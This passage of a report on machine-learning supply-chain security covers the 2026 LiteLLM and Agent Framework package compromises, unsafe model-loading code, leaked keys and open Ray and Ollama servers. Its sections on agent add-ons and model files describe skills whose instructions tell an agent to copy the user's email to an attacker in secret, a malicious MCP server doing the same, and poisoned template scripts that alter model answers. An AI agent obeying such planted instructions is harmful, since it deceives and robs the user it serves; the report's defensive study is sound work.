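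The table compares each step with the older control that could have stopped it.

| Step | Older control | What LiteLLM had, and why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Master key committed in public, May 27 | Block commits that contain keys; revoke any key that becomes public | Staff found the leak and planned to revoke the key, but never did |
| Owner's token taken from the agent platform, October 10 | A separate account for the tool, limited to the repositories it needs; tokens that expire | Two-factor login, which the token did not need |
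| Two engineers' tokens taken from internal pipelines | Release secrets only to reviewed code on protected branches | Trusted Publishing meant there was no permanent PyPI token to take, but the pipelines still held other powerful tokens |
| Release repository redirected | Review rules that no single account can switch off | Strict review, which blocked the first attempt; the owner's account could disable it |
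| Release started and approved | Approval by a second person, using a device that an intruder can't reach | The office device, until LiteLLM relaxed the rule that week |
| Package built from the attacker's source | Refuse source from an unexpected repository; reproducible builds that outsiders can check | Signatures and Trusted Publishing, which worked as designed but did not judge the source |

Revoking the master key in May would have taken a few minutes and closed the attacker's way in. But the owner's token did more damage because it defeated several protections at once. LiteLLM's first report said the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls". These controls weren't very independent, since the same owner could change the code, the review rules and the approval rule.

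For the same reason, the relaxed approval rule probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule, and thinks they used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the logs. The stricter rule would have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, but when they switched off the protections on the release repository, nobody reacted in time to stop the release.

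The controls LiteLLM added after March made the second attack harder. In March, a single stolen PyPI token was enough to publish malware. In October, the attacker needed the master key, the owner's token, and either two engineers' tokens or another easily noticed change to the rules. The attacker also spent eleven days inside the company's systems.

Trusted Publishing can stop a compromised developer account from publishing a malicious package only if the account can't change or start the release workflow. The accounts that LiteLLM's attacker controlled could do both. Some developers still expect more protection than this. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, describes a setup in which maintainers hold no PyPI tokens and concludes that "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

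In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's keyless method. An intruder can no longer steal the key, but the change probably would not have prevented the October attack. Under the instructions reproduced in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users check a signature by confirming that it came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's release repository. The October attacker controlled that repository and ran the release through it, so the malicious images would presumably have passed this check.

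Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code reveals the tampering, and Singh (2026) did this on the day of the attack in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. The source archive (sdist) contained one extra line in a build settings file, which told the build tool to include a folder that did not exist in the public repository. The sdist did not contain the folder either, so someone reading only the sdist would have seen one unfamiliar setting and none of the malware.

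The comparison was also messy. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit labeled version 1.108.0, and the released files matched a later commit more closely. Five files differed from that later commit, but four of the differences were harmless edits that also appear in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so an automated check would probably have flagged those releases too. Reproducible builds would give a clearer answer because anyone could rebuild the wheel from the public source and compare hashes, but a project must adopt them before an attack to benefit.

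### Why the malware ran in programs that never used LiteLLM

A Python library's code normally runs only after a program imports it. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how that version took advantage of the way Python starts up, so even someone who had installed LiteLLM and forgotten about it could be at risk.

Whenever Python starts, it reads any `.pth` files in the folder of installed packages. These files usually list extra folders where Python should look for code, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with `import`. It also runs a file called `sitecustomize.py` if there is one. These features have legitimate uses, such as turning on a tool that measures how much of a program its tests cover. But any package can install such files, and the malicious LiteLLM release installed both kinds. After that, starting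 any Python program in the same environment ran the malware.

Pip is a Python program, so using it to repair the installation could start the malware again. Park reports that users should delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM.

The startup files launched two programs. The first collected cloud passwords, SSH keys, saved browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. If it found a LiteLLM proxy's database, it also took all the AI provider keys stored there. It sent all this to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own, registered eight days earlier. The second ran only on Linux and macOS. It stayed in the background and checked every hour for new code to run, so removing the library would not necessarily end the attacker's access.

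### Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026

Four weeks later, someone used the same startup trick in Agent Framework, Microsoft's library for building AI agents, which people download from PyPI about 41,000 times a week. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis by three researchers at the security company Wiz, reports that two malicious versions appeared on November 17, at 20:35 and 21:08 UTC, and that both were gone by about 21:30. The malware searched mainly for access to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

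This attack looks more like LiteLLM's in March than the one in October. Microsoft's GitHub repository had no tag or release for the first malicious version, 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel and an sdist together, along with a matching version of a companion package, but 1.26.1 was only a wheel. Read and colleagues think someone may have built it outside the normal process and uploaded it directly.

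How the attacker got permission to upload is unknown. Microsoft had not explained the cause by November 22, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026). Another Microsoft package, durabletask, was compromised earlier in the year after someone stole its PyPI token, but Wiz has not linked the two attacks. If the attacker uploaded the files directly, a tool that accepted only releases attested by Microsoft's usual workflow would have rejected them, but an equivalent check might well have accepted the October LiteLLM release.

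The second malicious version also exploited short-lived credentials. When it ran inside a GitHub workflow that was allowed to request identity statements, it requested them from GitHub. If a company had set up Azure to trust that workflow, the attacker could exchange the statements for access to the company's cloud. Trusted Publishing relies on the same kind of identity statement. Short-lived credentials protect against someone who steals a saved password, but they offer little protection from malicious code already running inside a trusted pipeline.

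None of the malicious versions of Ultralytics, LiteLLM or Agent Framework stayed on PyPI for a full day, so waiting even 24 hours before installing a new release would have avoided them all.

### How many people lost credentials

Nobody knows how many victims these attacks had, and the published figures count different things. The most common figure for the March attack on LiteLLM is more than 2,500 organizations. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported in August that these organizations' data had leaked online. The headline of Ofonagoro (2026), *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, presents the exposure as fact, but Ofonagoro writes only that the malicious releases "may have exposed" the credentials of these organizations and of hundreds of thousands of build pipelines. An exposed key might have expired or given access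 to very little, so far fewer organizations could have suffered a serious break-in.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in the October attack. Martin writes that the attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but Park notes that mirrors and automated build systems inflate the count. The PyPI figure could also exclude some victims, because many people run LiteLLM from a container image.

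At least some of the stolen credentials worked. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals can use such accounts to run models at the owners' expense. Martin found no organization that had publicly confirmed a breach, but companies often don't disclose breaches, and a victim might not connect a large bill in November with a package it installed in October. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the malicious version on an internet-connected computer to assume that the attacker had their credentials.

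Agent Framework has the firmest victim count, because the malware sent stolen data to a free account on a public website that records incoming messages. Wiz confirmed that the account had captured at most 50 messages. A machine had to send at least one message to lose any data, so at most 50 machines lost data. At its usual rate, the package would have had roughly 220 downloads in the 55 minutes or so that the malicious versions were available. The comparison is crude, because downloads vary by time of day and some would have been of older versions, but it suggests that download counts can overstate the number of victims several times over. Even so, a single build server can hold credentials for a company's entire cloud. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft advised customers to rebuild every affected environment and replace any credentials that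 might have been exposed.

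## How much outside code do machine-learning projects run without reading it?

Singh found the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the day of its release by comparing the package with the public source code. Few people who installed it would have thought to do that, and nobody could do it for everything an AI project runs. The 48 projects Cesarano and Monperrus measured had nearly four lines of dependency code for every line of their own. Projects also run unread code from Python files shipped with a model, files copied from other projects, and add-ons for AI agents (programs that let a language model take actions such as running commands or sending email).

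### Dependencies of dependencies

*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped the packages that people use to build with language models. The researchers searched PyPI and npm for terms such as "GPT" and "chatbot" and found 54,393 packages. A language model then sorted these by relevance, and the researchers checked the doubtful ones by hand. That left 13,486 packages with 28,704 dependency links between them. The map leaves out most general-purpose packages, so the real dependency trees are larger.

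About 85% of the packages in the map depend on at most one other package in it. The median dependency tree has two members, and the largest has 5,205. A few packages connect much of the rest: 1,891 others depend directly on openai, the library for calling OpenAI's models, 1,864 on the data-analysis library pandas, and 1,043 on transformers.

Hu and colleagues then traced 180 known vulnerabilities through the map. On average, a vulnerability affected 8.3 packages one step away, 142 packages two steps away and 238 packages three steps away. The medians were only 3, 5 and 31. The averages are much higher because a handful of flaws in heavily used packages spread very widely. One unsafe deserialization flaw in transformers reached 1,336 packages.

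These totals include packages that never call the flawed function, which can make a large difference, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found with compiled libraries. The list of vulnerabilities also depends on where people have looked. Of the 180 vulnerabilities, 148 came from huntr, a site that pays researchers for finding bugs in AI software. The count rose from zero in early 2023 to 159 by February 2025, probably in part because of the bounties.

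The concentration helps a reviewer with time to read only a few packages decide where to start, but it would help an attacker just as much. About 2,485 packages depend on openai directly or indirectly, so a single hijacked release could spread widely before anyone noticed.

### Python files shipped with a model

A model with a new design often comes with its own Python files, even when its weights are in safetensors. If the developer of the complaint sorter sets `trust_remote_code=True`, `from_pretrained` downloads those files and runs them with all her permissions. Unless she pins a commit, later loads will also run any code the model's owner has added since.

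Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, looked for custom code on five model hubs. They found it in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), 3.2% of those on OpenCSG and 4.65% of those on ModelScope. The other two hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab (a collection of computer vision projects), had only 42 repositories between them, all of which contained custom code.

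The count relied on tags and file names, so it probably includes some models that would load without the custom code. But the share of repositories with custom code can understate how many people run it, because some models that came with it, such as DeepSeek-R1, are very popular.

The study shows that developers regularly run into the setting, but it counted models, so it can't show how often projects switch the setting on. Siddiq and colleagues collected 222 GitHub issues and 297 proposed code changes whose titles named `trust_remote_code` or its PyTorch Hub equivalent. Some developers thought the setting only let the library read metadata, and others confused it with pinning a version. Hugging Face displays a warning about custom code, but the sample code on a model's page, which many people presumably copy, has no warning beside the setting.

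It is harder to say whether the custom code is dangerous. About half of the Python files in these repositories could run while a model loads. One code checker flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its warnings there concerned `assert` statements, an ordinary way to check for errors. Another checker flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe deserialization, so a model can still use pickle through its custom code even if its weights don't. A search for known malware signatures found no clear malware, which is mildly reassuring, but such a search would miss anything new. The scanners that Hugging Face uses for models mainly examine saved model files and do little to check the Python files beside them.

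*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) shows that checks on a model's weights can miss tampering in other files. Many models come with a script that puts the user's message into a template and tidies up the answer, and a settings file that the script reads. The researchers altered only these files and left the weights of 15 models unchanged, so a hash of the weights would still match. The altered script changed the model's answer only when the altered settings were also present, so a check of either file alone could miss the problem.

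The attack can change an answer only after the model has written it. It also needs a secret value at runtime, so the attacker must have some influence over the computer running the program. Someone who read the whole script might also wonder why it compares hashes before displaying an answer. Still, a developer who verifies only the weights leaves the rest of the download unchecked. Pinning the repository to a commit hash would at least keep any scripts, templates and settings stored in it from changing later.

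### Files copied from another project

Inference servers, the programs that run large models, often split their work among several processes that send each other messages. Many use a messaging library called ZeroMQ. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives and unpickles a message in one call. If strangers can connect, they can run code on the server by sending it a message.

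Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

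Each team had to fix the flaw itself. In May 2025, vLLM replaced the vulnerable engine with a newer one, and NVIDIA added a check that the sender of each message holds a shared key. Modular switched to a safer message format in June. When Oligo published its findings that November, SGLang had only partly fixed the problem and Sarathi-Serve, a research project, had not fixed it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

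Oligo Security attributes all of these flaws to one project copying another's code. The evidence of copying is good for SGLang and Modular. But Meta and NVIDIA could have made the mistake independently, since ZeroMQ's Python library includes the unsafe function and, as Oligo notes, documentation rarely warns about it.

Copied code has spread flaws through ordinary software for years. In 2017, Felix Fischer and colleagues examined 1.3 million Android apps and found that 15.4% contained security-related code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Of the apps with such code, 97.9% had at least one insecure snippet. In 2018, the security company Snyk reported a flaw called Zip Slip, which let a malicious archive overwrite files outside the folder it was unpacked into. Thousands of projects had the flaw, partly because Java had no standard high-level function for unpacking archives,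 so programmers shared snippets instead. ShadowMQ affected far fewer projects, but these were servers that many companies use to run their models.

A fix in the original code doesn't reach the copies, because the tools that deliver fixes work with package names and versions. If a security notice says that a flaw affects vLLM before a certain version, scanners look for the affected versions in dependency lists, and update bots propose a newer one. A file pasted into SGLang appears in no dependency list. Its new maintainers may also have edited it, so the original fix might not work without changes. To find such copies, someone has to search the code for the dangerous pattern, as Oligo did.

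### Add-ons for AI agents

Agents have two common kinds of add-on. A tool server offers functions that the agent can call, such as one that sends email. The agent usually calls them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A skill is a folder that contains written instructions in a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts. The agent reads the instructions and can run the scripts with the user's permissions.

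Agent skills can contain ordinary malware, but an attacker can also write instructions for the agent to follow. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labeled 632 harmful or risky features in 157 malicious skills. They found 84% of these features in the SKILL.md files, which hold the agent's instructions, and 8.5% in executable code. One skill, called email, secretly sent a copy of every message to the attacker.

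Most attacks that use agent skills rely on an old method, tricking someone into running conventional malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found that 607 of them told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious differ by a factor of nearly 300. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports ClawHub's own verdicts and cites an earlier audit by the security company Koi. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compiles the warnings that three marketplaces displayed, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of a sample from two marketplaces.

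| Count | Skills | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 from two registries | Screened all for suspicious patterns, ran 4,287 suspects, then reviewed 762 by hand | 0.16% malicious |
| Koi, early 2026 | 2,857 from ClawHub | Company audit | 11.9% malicious |
| Holzbauer and colleagues, March 2026 | Three marketplaces | The marketplaces' own scanners | 6% to 46.8% flagged |
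| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | 67,453 from ClawHub | The registry's verdict, from a language model that had three scanners' results | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious |
| Pandey and colleagues, July–August 2026 | 6,309 from two marketplaces | A language model read each skill and scored it | 3.3% malicious, 2.1% suspicious |

The largest figures are the least useful, because a scanner may flag a skill merely for being able to do something risky. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 skills that two scanners had flagged with the GitHub projects around them, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Because all of these skills had already been flagged, that percentage is a poor estimate of the rate among skills in general. The comparison could also miss a malicious skill if an attacker built a convincing project around it.

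The rates also depend on what each source counted and when. About a third of the skills with threat signals in Pandey and colleagues' sample were openly offered hacking tools, which may pose no danger to the person who installs them. A single attacker can also change the total considerably, since one was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Koi's much higher rate came from an early period when ClawHub was small and under attack. ClawHub's later figure covers only skills that were still public.

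The 0.16% figure has the strongest evidence, because two researchers checked what each skill did when it ran, but it is a lower bound. In a sample of suspects that the test had not confirmed, 1.9% were missed attacks, which would add about 80 to the total. Another 93% contained triggers that had not gone off during the 60-second test, so the test could not show what they would do.

Malicious tool servers seem rarer, although researchers have less evidence about them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined 67,057 servers and found 18 with suspicious tool descriptions and 833 with vulnerabilities. A malicious server with an innocent description would not be among the 18. In September 2025, Koi reported a malicious server called postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email. Its early versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 began copying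 every message to an outside address.

Browser extensions provide a rough comparison. In 2014, Alexandros Kapravelos and colleagues ran 48,332 Chrome extensions in a test system called Hulk. They identified 130 (0.27%) as malicious and another 4,712 as suspicious, so there too the suspicious group was much larger. Google reported that potentially harmful apps made up 0.04% of downloads from its Play store in 2018. This number comes from the store's owner and counts downloads, so an obscure malicious app barely affects it. The confirmed rate for skills is similar to the rate Hulk found for extensions, which suggests that agent marketplaces have the same problem as older add-on stores, on a similar scale. Malicious skills differ from malicious extensions in what they can do once installed.

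### How well the older remedies work

Phones and browsers limit that damage by giving each program only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. An Android app can't use the camera without permission. Skills have a similar-looking field where the author lists tools, but in at least one major agent, listing a tool only lets the agent use it without asking, and unlisted tools aren't blocked. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills filled in the field, and 59% of those left out something the skill could do. Half of all the skills they scanned showed signs of being able to run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user can.

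Least privilege works better when the software enforces it. PickleBall, for example, blocked every malicious model in its test without relying on the models' authors to declare anything.

A sandbox limits what unread code can reach, as Google's container did with Saraf and Balassiano's malicious model. Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five hubs they studied fully sandboxes custom model code, so developers have to sandbox it themselves. This is fairly easy for the complaint sorter, which can still sort complaints in a container with no access keys or internet connection.

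Agents are harder to confine because they often need the same access that an attacker wants. About one in ten skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would make theft much harder, but it would also stop some of those skills from working.

A company can also review outside code before copying it to its private index, or internal mirror. Quick reviews can be unreliable, as public marketplaces show. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) reports uploading a malicious tool server to sharing platforms, one of which, Glama, labeled it "safe to use". Automated scanners also tend to catch different things. Koc and colleagues report that of the 206 skills ClawHub judged malicious, the antivirus service VirusTotal flagged 150, but a scanner for excessive permissions flagged only 14.

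An internal reviewer has far fewer items to check. The mirror keeps serving the copy that the reviewer approved, so a company that had approved an early version of postmark-mcp would not have received version 1.0.16 automatically. Some checks are also cheap. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill to have a language model compare each skill with its project. In He and colleagues' simulation, having 100 npm maintainers pin their dependencies and review every update reduced the average reach of an attack by 30%, assuming the maintainers recognized every malicious release.

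Using fewer dependencies reduces the amount of code to review and the number of people who can publish into a project. Many projects have something to remove, since some machine-learning containers consist mostly of unneeded material. But the most important packages are usually the hardest to give up, and a project built on language models may have no practical substitute for transformers. Some developers avoid a dependency by copying the few functions they need into their own code. This protects them from a hijacked release, but they stop receiving security fixes automatically, which is how SGLang ended up with vLLM's flaw.

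## Why do leaked keys and unprotected servers keep exposing machine-learning systems?

The developer of the complaint sorter could read every line of outside code she ran and still lose control of her project by publishing one of her access keys or running a server that accepts commands from anyone who connects to it. Programmers have made both mistakes for decades. Machine-learning projects provide more chances to make them because they often use several paid services, each with its own key, and run on expensive computers that people share over a network.

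### How keys end up in public

An access key is a long string of characters that a program sends to a service such as OpenAI to identify the account it is using. Anyone else who sends the same string can usually do whatever the account's owner allowed the program to do. Pasting the key into the code is the quickest way to get a program working, but anyone who gets a copy of that code also gets the key. Notebooks can leak even keys that were never in the code, because they save the output of each piece of code. If a developer prints her settings once to check them, the key can stay in the saved file.

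GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, scans new public commits on GitHub. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets (keys, passwords and certificates) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

About 1.28 million of the secrets, or 4.5%, were for AI services. This was 81% more than the year before, but part of the increase may be because GitGuardian added many AI services to its scanner that year. GitGuardian found another 24,008 secrets in settings files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, and 2,117 of them worked when tested. Some official setup guides tell users to put their keys in these files.

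In 2025, 3.2% of commits co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long, so the rate per line of code may have been similar. By December, the rate per commit had fallen to the human level.

People have also found working keys on model hubs and in training data. In late 2023, Bar Lanyado and colleagues at Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens. They found 1,681 that worked, of which 655 could change files as well as read them. Some gave control of the accounts behind well-known models, including Meta's Llama 2, so an attacker could have replaced a model under its real name. In February 2025, Truffle Security reported 11,908 working keys and passwords in one archive from Common Crawl, a copy of much of the public web that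 many companies use to train language models.

### Why deleting a commit does not revoke a key

If the developer notices a key in her code and deletes it in a new commit, the old commit still contains it. She can rewrite the repository's history to remove the old commit, but other people may have already copied the repository, and automated scanners, including ones run by attackers, constantly search new commits for keys. More importantly, the service that issued the key keeps accepting it until she revokes it in her account there. That is why overwriting the commit that contained LiteLLM's master key did not keep the attacker out.

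Most owners seem not to revoke leaked keys. GitGuardian found that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The share was 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Each year covers a different group of keys, but the small differences suggest that an owner who doesn't revoke a leaked key in the first year probably never will.

GitGuardian thinks owners are afraid that revoking a leaked key will break their own systems, because the same key may be in build scripts, container images and colleagues' settings. Data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack on npm packages that collected secrets from 6,943 machines, supports this. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, and 59% of the machines were build servers. GitGuardian also found thousands of companies' own code servers and container registries open to the internet,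 and 18% of the container images it scanned contained secrets. Some registries went offline within weeks, but several of the keys they had exposed still worked.

### The attacks on open MongoDB databases

A server program can be set to accept requests only from its own machine, by listening on an address called localhost, or from every network the machine is connected to. If it listens on every network and no firewall blocks outside requests, anyone on the internet can reach it, and a login is the only protection left.

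MongoDB, a popular database program, was often left unprotected. Krebs on Security (2017) explained that a server with the default settings let anyone read, copy, overwrite or delete its databases. The danger was already known in December 2015, when John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for devices and services on the internet, counted at least 35,000 open MongoDB databases. By January 2017, some estimates were as high as 99,000, according to eWEEK (2017).

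In late December 2016, the security researcher Victor Gevers found a database whose contents someone had replaced with a ransom note. Within two weeks, attackers had hit over a quarter of all MongoDB databases on the internet, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017). They soon began replacing each other's notes, so victims could easily pay someone who had never had their data. Another wave hit MongoDB in September 2017. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) lists similar attacks on the databases Elasticsearch and CouchDB, and attributes them to default settings that put convenience first.

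### ShadowRay

Ray, which Anyscale develops, runs Python programs, such as those that train models, across a cluster of computers. Users send it jobs over the network. Until November 2025 it had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach a cluster could run any command on it.

Oligo Security's *ShadowRay*, published in March 2024, describes attackers taking over unprotected computing clusters at hundreds of organizations. The earliest sign of an attack dates from September 5, 2023. The attackers mostly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, but the clusters also held database passwords, SSH keys and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and Hugging Face. Some of the Hugging Face tokens could overwrite existing models. An attacker could therefore have used a token leaked from an open server to tamper with a model, although Oligo describes the tampering only as a possibility.

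A new group attacked Ray clusters in 2025, according to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025). The attackers sent a small job to many internet addresses. Any machine that ran it contacted a server they were monitoring, which showed them that the machine was vulnerable. They then used Ray's scheduler to install cryptocurrency miners on every computer in each vulnerable cluster. The miners used only about 60% of the processors, to avoid attention, and checked for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the attackers' repository on November 5, and within five days they had a replacement on GitHub.

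### Was the missing login a vulnerability?

Anyscale knew about Ray's missing login before the first campaign became public. Researchers had reported five flaws in Ray in 2023, and the company fixed four. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that the fifth, the missing login, was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so Anyscale expected users to keep untrusted machines off the cluster's network. It worried that a login would make people careless about this, but still promised to add one as an extra layer of protection.

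Oligo replied that people didn't use Ray the way Anyscale intended. Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on every network. The industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs. Many scanners also ignored the flaw because the public vulnerability record listed it as "disputed", so users often got no warning.

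Anyscale's first argument shows that a cluster needs a firewall, but a login is still useful because it can stop people who get onto the network without permission. The worry about false confidence is more reasonable, but many users were already running open clusters without realizing the danger. Anyscale's own hosted version of Ray had a login.

Anyscale first responded to the attacks with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet (*Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*). It did not release Ray 2.52.0, which can require a token, until November 2025, two years after promising authentication. The token is a shared password that every computer in the cluster must send. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) called the feature "opt-out", but users had to switch it on.

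The new default, which leaves token authentication off, started a second dispute. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* lists it as a vulnerability with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The organization that had assigned the flaw an official number withdrew the number six days later because, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. By that standard, a company can largely decide which dangerous defaults count as flaws by stating how it expects people to use its product.

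Another flaw weakened the case for relying on a trusted network. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could reach a copy of Ray listening only on the developer's own laptop. The page tricked Firefox or Safari into treating the attacker's site and the local Ray dashboard as the same site, then sent Ray a job. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, but in August 2026 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to update. Tokens would also have blocked the attack, but they were still optional at the time. According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 requires them by default for single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 for all clusters.

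### How many servers are open

Scanning services such as Shodan and Censys try to connect to addresses across the internet and identify programs from their replies. The services' counts can differ greatly.

| Service | Date | Count | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | March 2024 | 315 hosts | Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), a search for exposed dashboards |
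| Ray | November 2025 | More than 230,000 servers | Lumelsky and Elbaz, a Shodan search |
| Ollama | 293 days of scanning | 175,108 hosts | SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, repeated scans with Censys |
| Ollama | April 2026 | About 25,000 servers | AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026), one researcher's scan |

Oligo wrote of "thousands" of exposed Ray servers in the same month that Censys found 315. Each cluster can contain many machines, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem. The jump to 230,000 is harder to explain. Lumelsky and Elbaz note that some of these servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and the real number of open clusters could be far lower. Scanners also miss servers. Durumeric (2025) estimates that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten most common ports but only 62% across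 all ports, and neither Ray nor Ollama uses a very common port.

Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer. SentinelOne's total includes every address the company saw over almost ten months, so a home computer whose internet address changes could be counted several times. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that about 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity. That number is close to the April count and is probably a better estimate of how many hosts are open at any one time.

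Strangers can run models on these servers at the owner's expense. Almost half of the hosts in SentinelOne's scans also offered tool calling, which lets a model use other programs. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that an outsider could use to read an Ollama server's memory, including any access keys in it, with three requests and no password.

### How well the older remedies work

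Making databases listen only on the local machine by default has helped less than one might expect. Some MongoDB installers already set this default by 2015, yet Matherly found many newer versions among the open databases. He thought people had either changed the setting or kept their old settings files when they upgraded. MongoDB made the default universal in version 3.6, at the end of 2017. In July 2020, Gevers still found ransom notes on 22,900 databases without passwords. That number is well below the highest estimates from 2017, but it counts only databases that one attacker had hit, so we can't tell from it how much the new default helped.

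Ollama also listens only locally unless the user changes a setting, according to OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*. The owners of the exposed servers presumably wanted to use them from another computer and, in doing so, opened them to everyone. Containers can undo the default too, because a program inside one usually has to listen on every network interface before anything outside the container can reach it. Adlice's *Apocalypse now* warns that the MongoDB container image came with open access and no password.

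A required login protects people who do need remote access. Jupyter, the most popular notebook software, has required a token by default since December 2016. PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* describes the same default for TorchServe, a program that serves models. Ray's newest version won't start a cluster without a token unless the user turns the protection off. It is too early to know how many clusters this will close to outsiders, since older versions will keep running. Ray's tokens also never expire, and Ray stores them unencrypted, so someone could leak a working token by committing it to GitHub.

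Credentials that expire soon and grant little access limit the damage when a key leaks. In 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft researchers trying to share some AI models had published a link to an entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. The link also let visitors change the files, some of which were pickles, and was valid until 2051. A read-only link to one folder that expired after a month would have prevented almost all of this. Short-lived publishing credentials limit damage in the same way.

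Automatic scanning can stop a key before it becomes public. Since early 2024, GitHub has by default blocked uploads to public repositories that contain a key in a format it recognizes. GitGuardian thinks this partly explains why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable. But new companies' keys get through until GitHub can recognize their format, and GitGuardian found 113,000 from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Keys tied to a particular service, which GitHub can recognize most easily, rose from 46% to 55% of all the secrets GitGuardian found. GitGuardian's scanner improved over the year, so the rise doesn't prove that blocking failed, but there is no sign of a large drop in these keys.

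Revoking leaked keys works best when it doesn't depend on the owner. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations whose private keys for website certificates had leaked, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then contacted the certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and had all the certificates revoked. GitHub similarly reports leaked keys to the services that issued them, some of which revoke the keys automatically. Automatic revocation can break a working program without warning, but it gives the owner a reason to replace the key.

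## Can models and datasets be signed, listed and traced like software?

If an attacker had used one of the leaked Hugging Face tokens to replace Llama 2's files, a signature from Meta could have revealed the change. Software developers have such signatures, as well as bills of materials and notices that warn users about flawed components. Engineers have adapted signatures and bills of materials for models, but models still have almost nothing like those notices.

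### How model signing works

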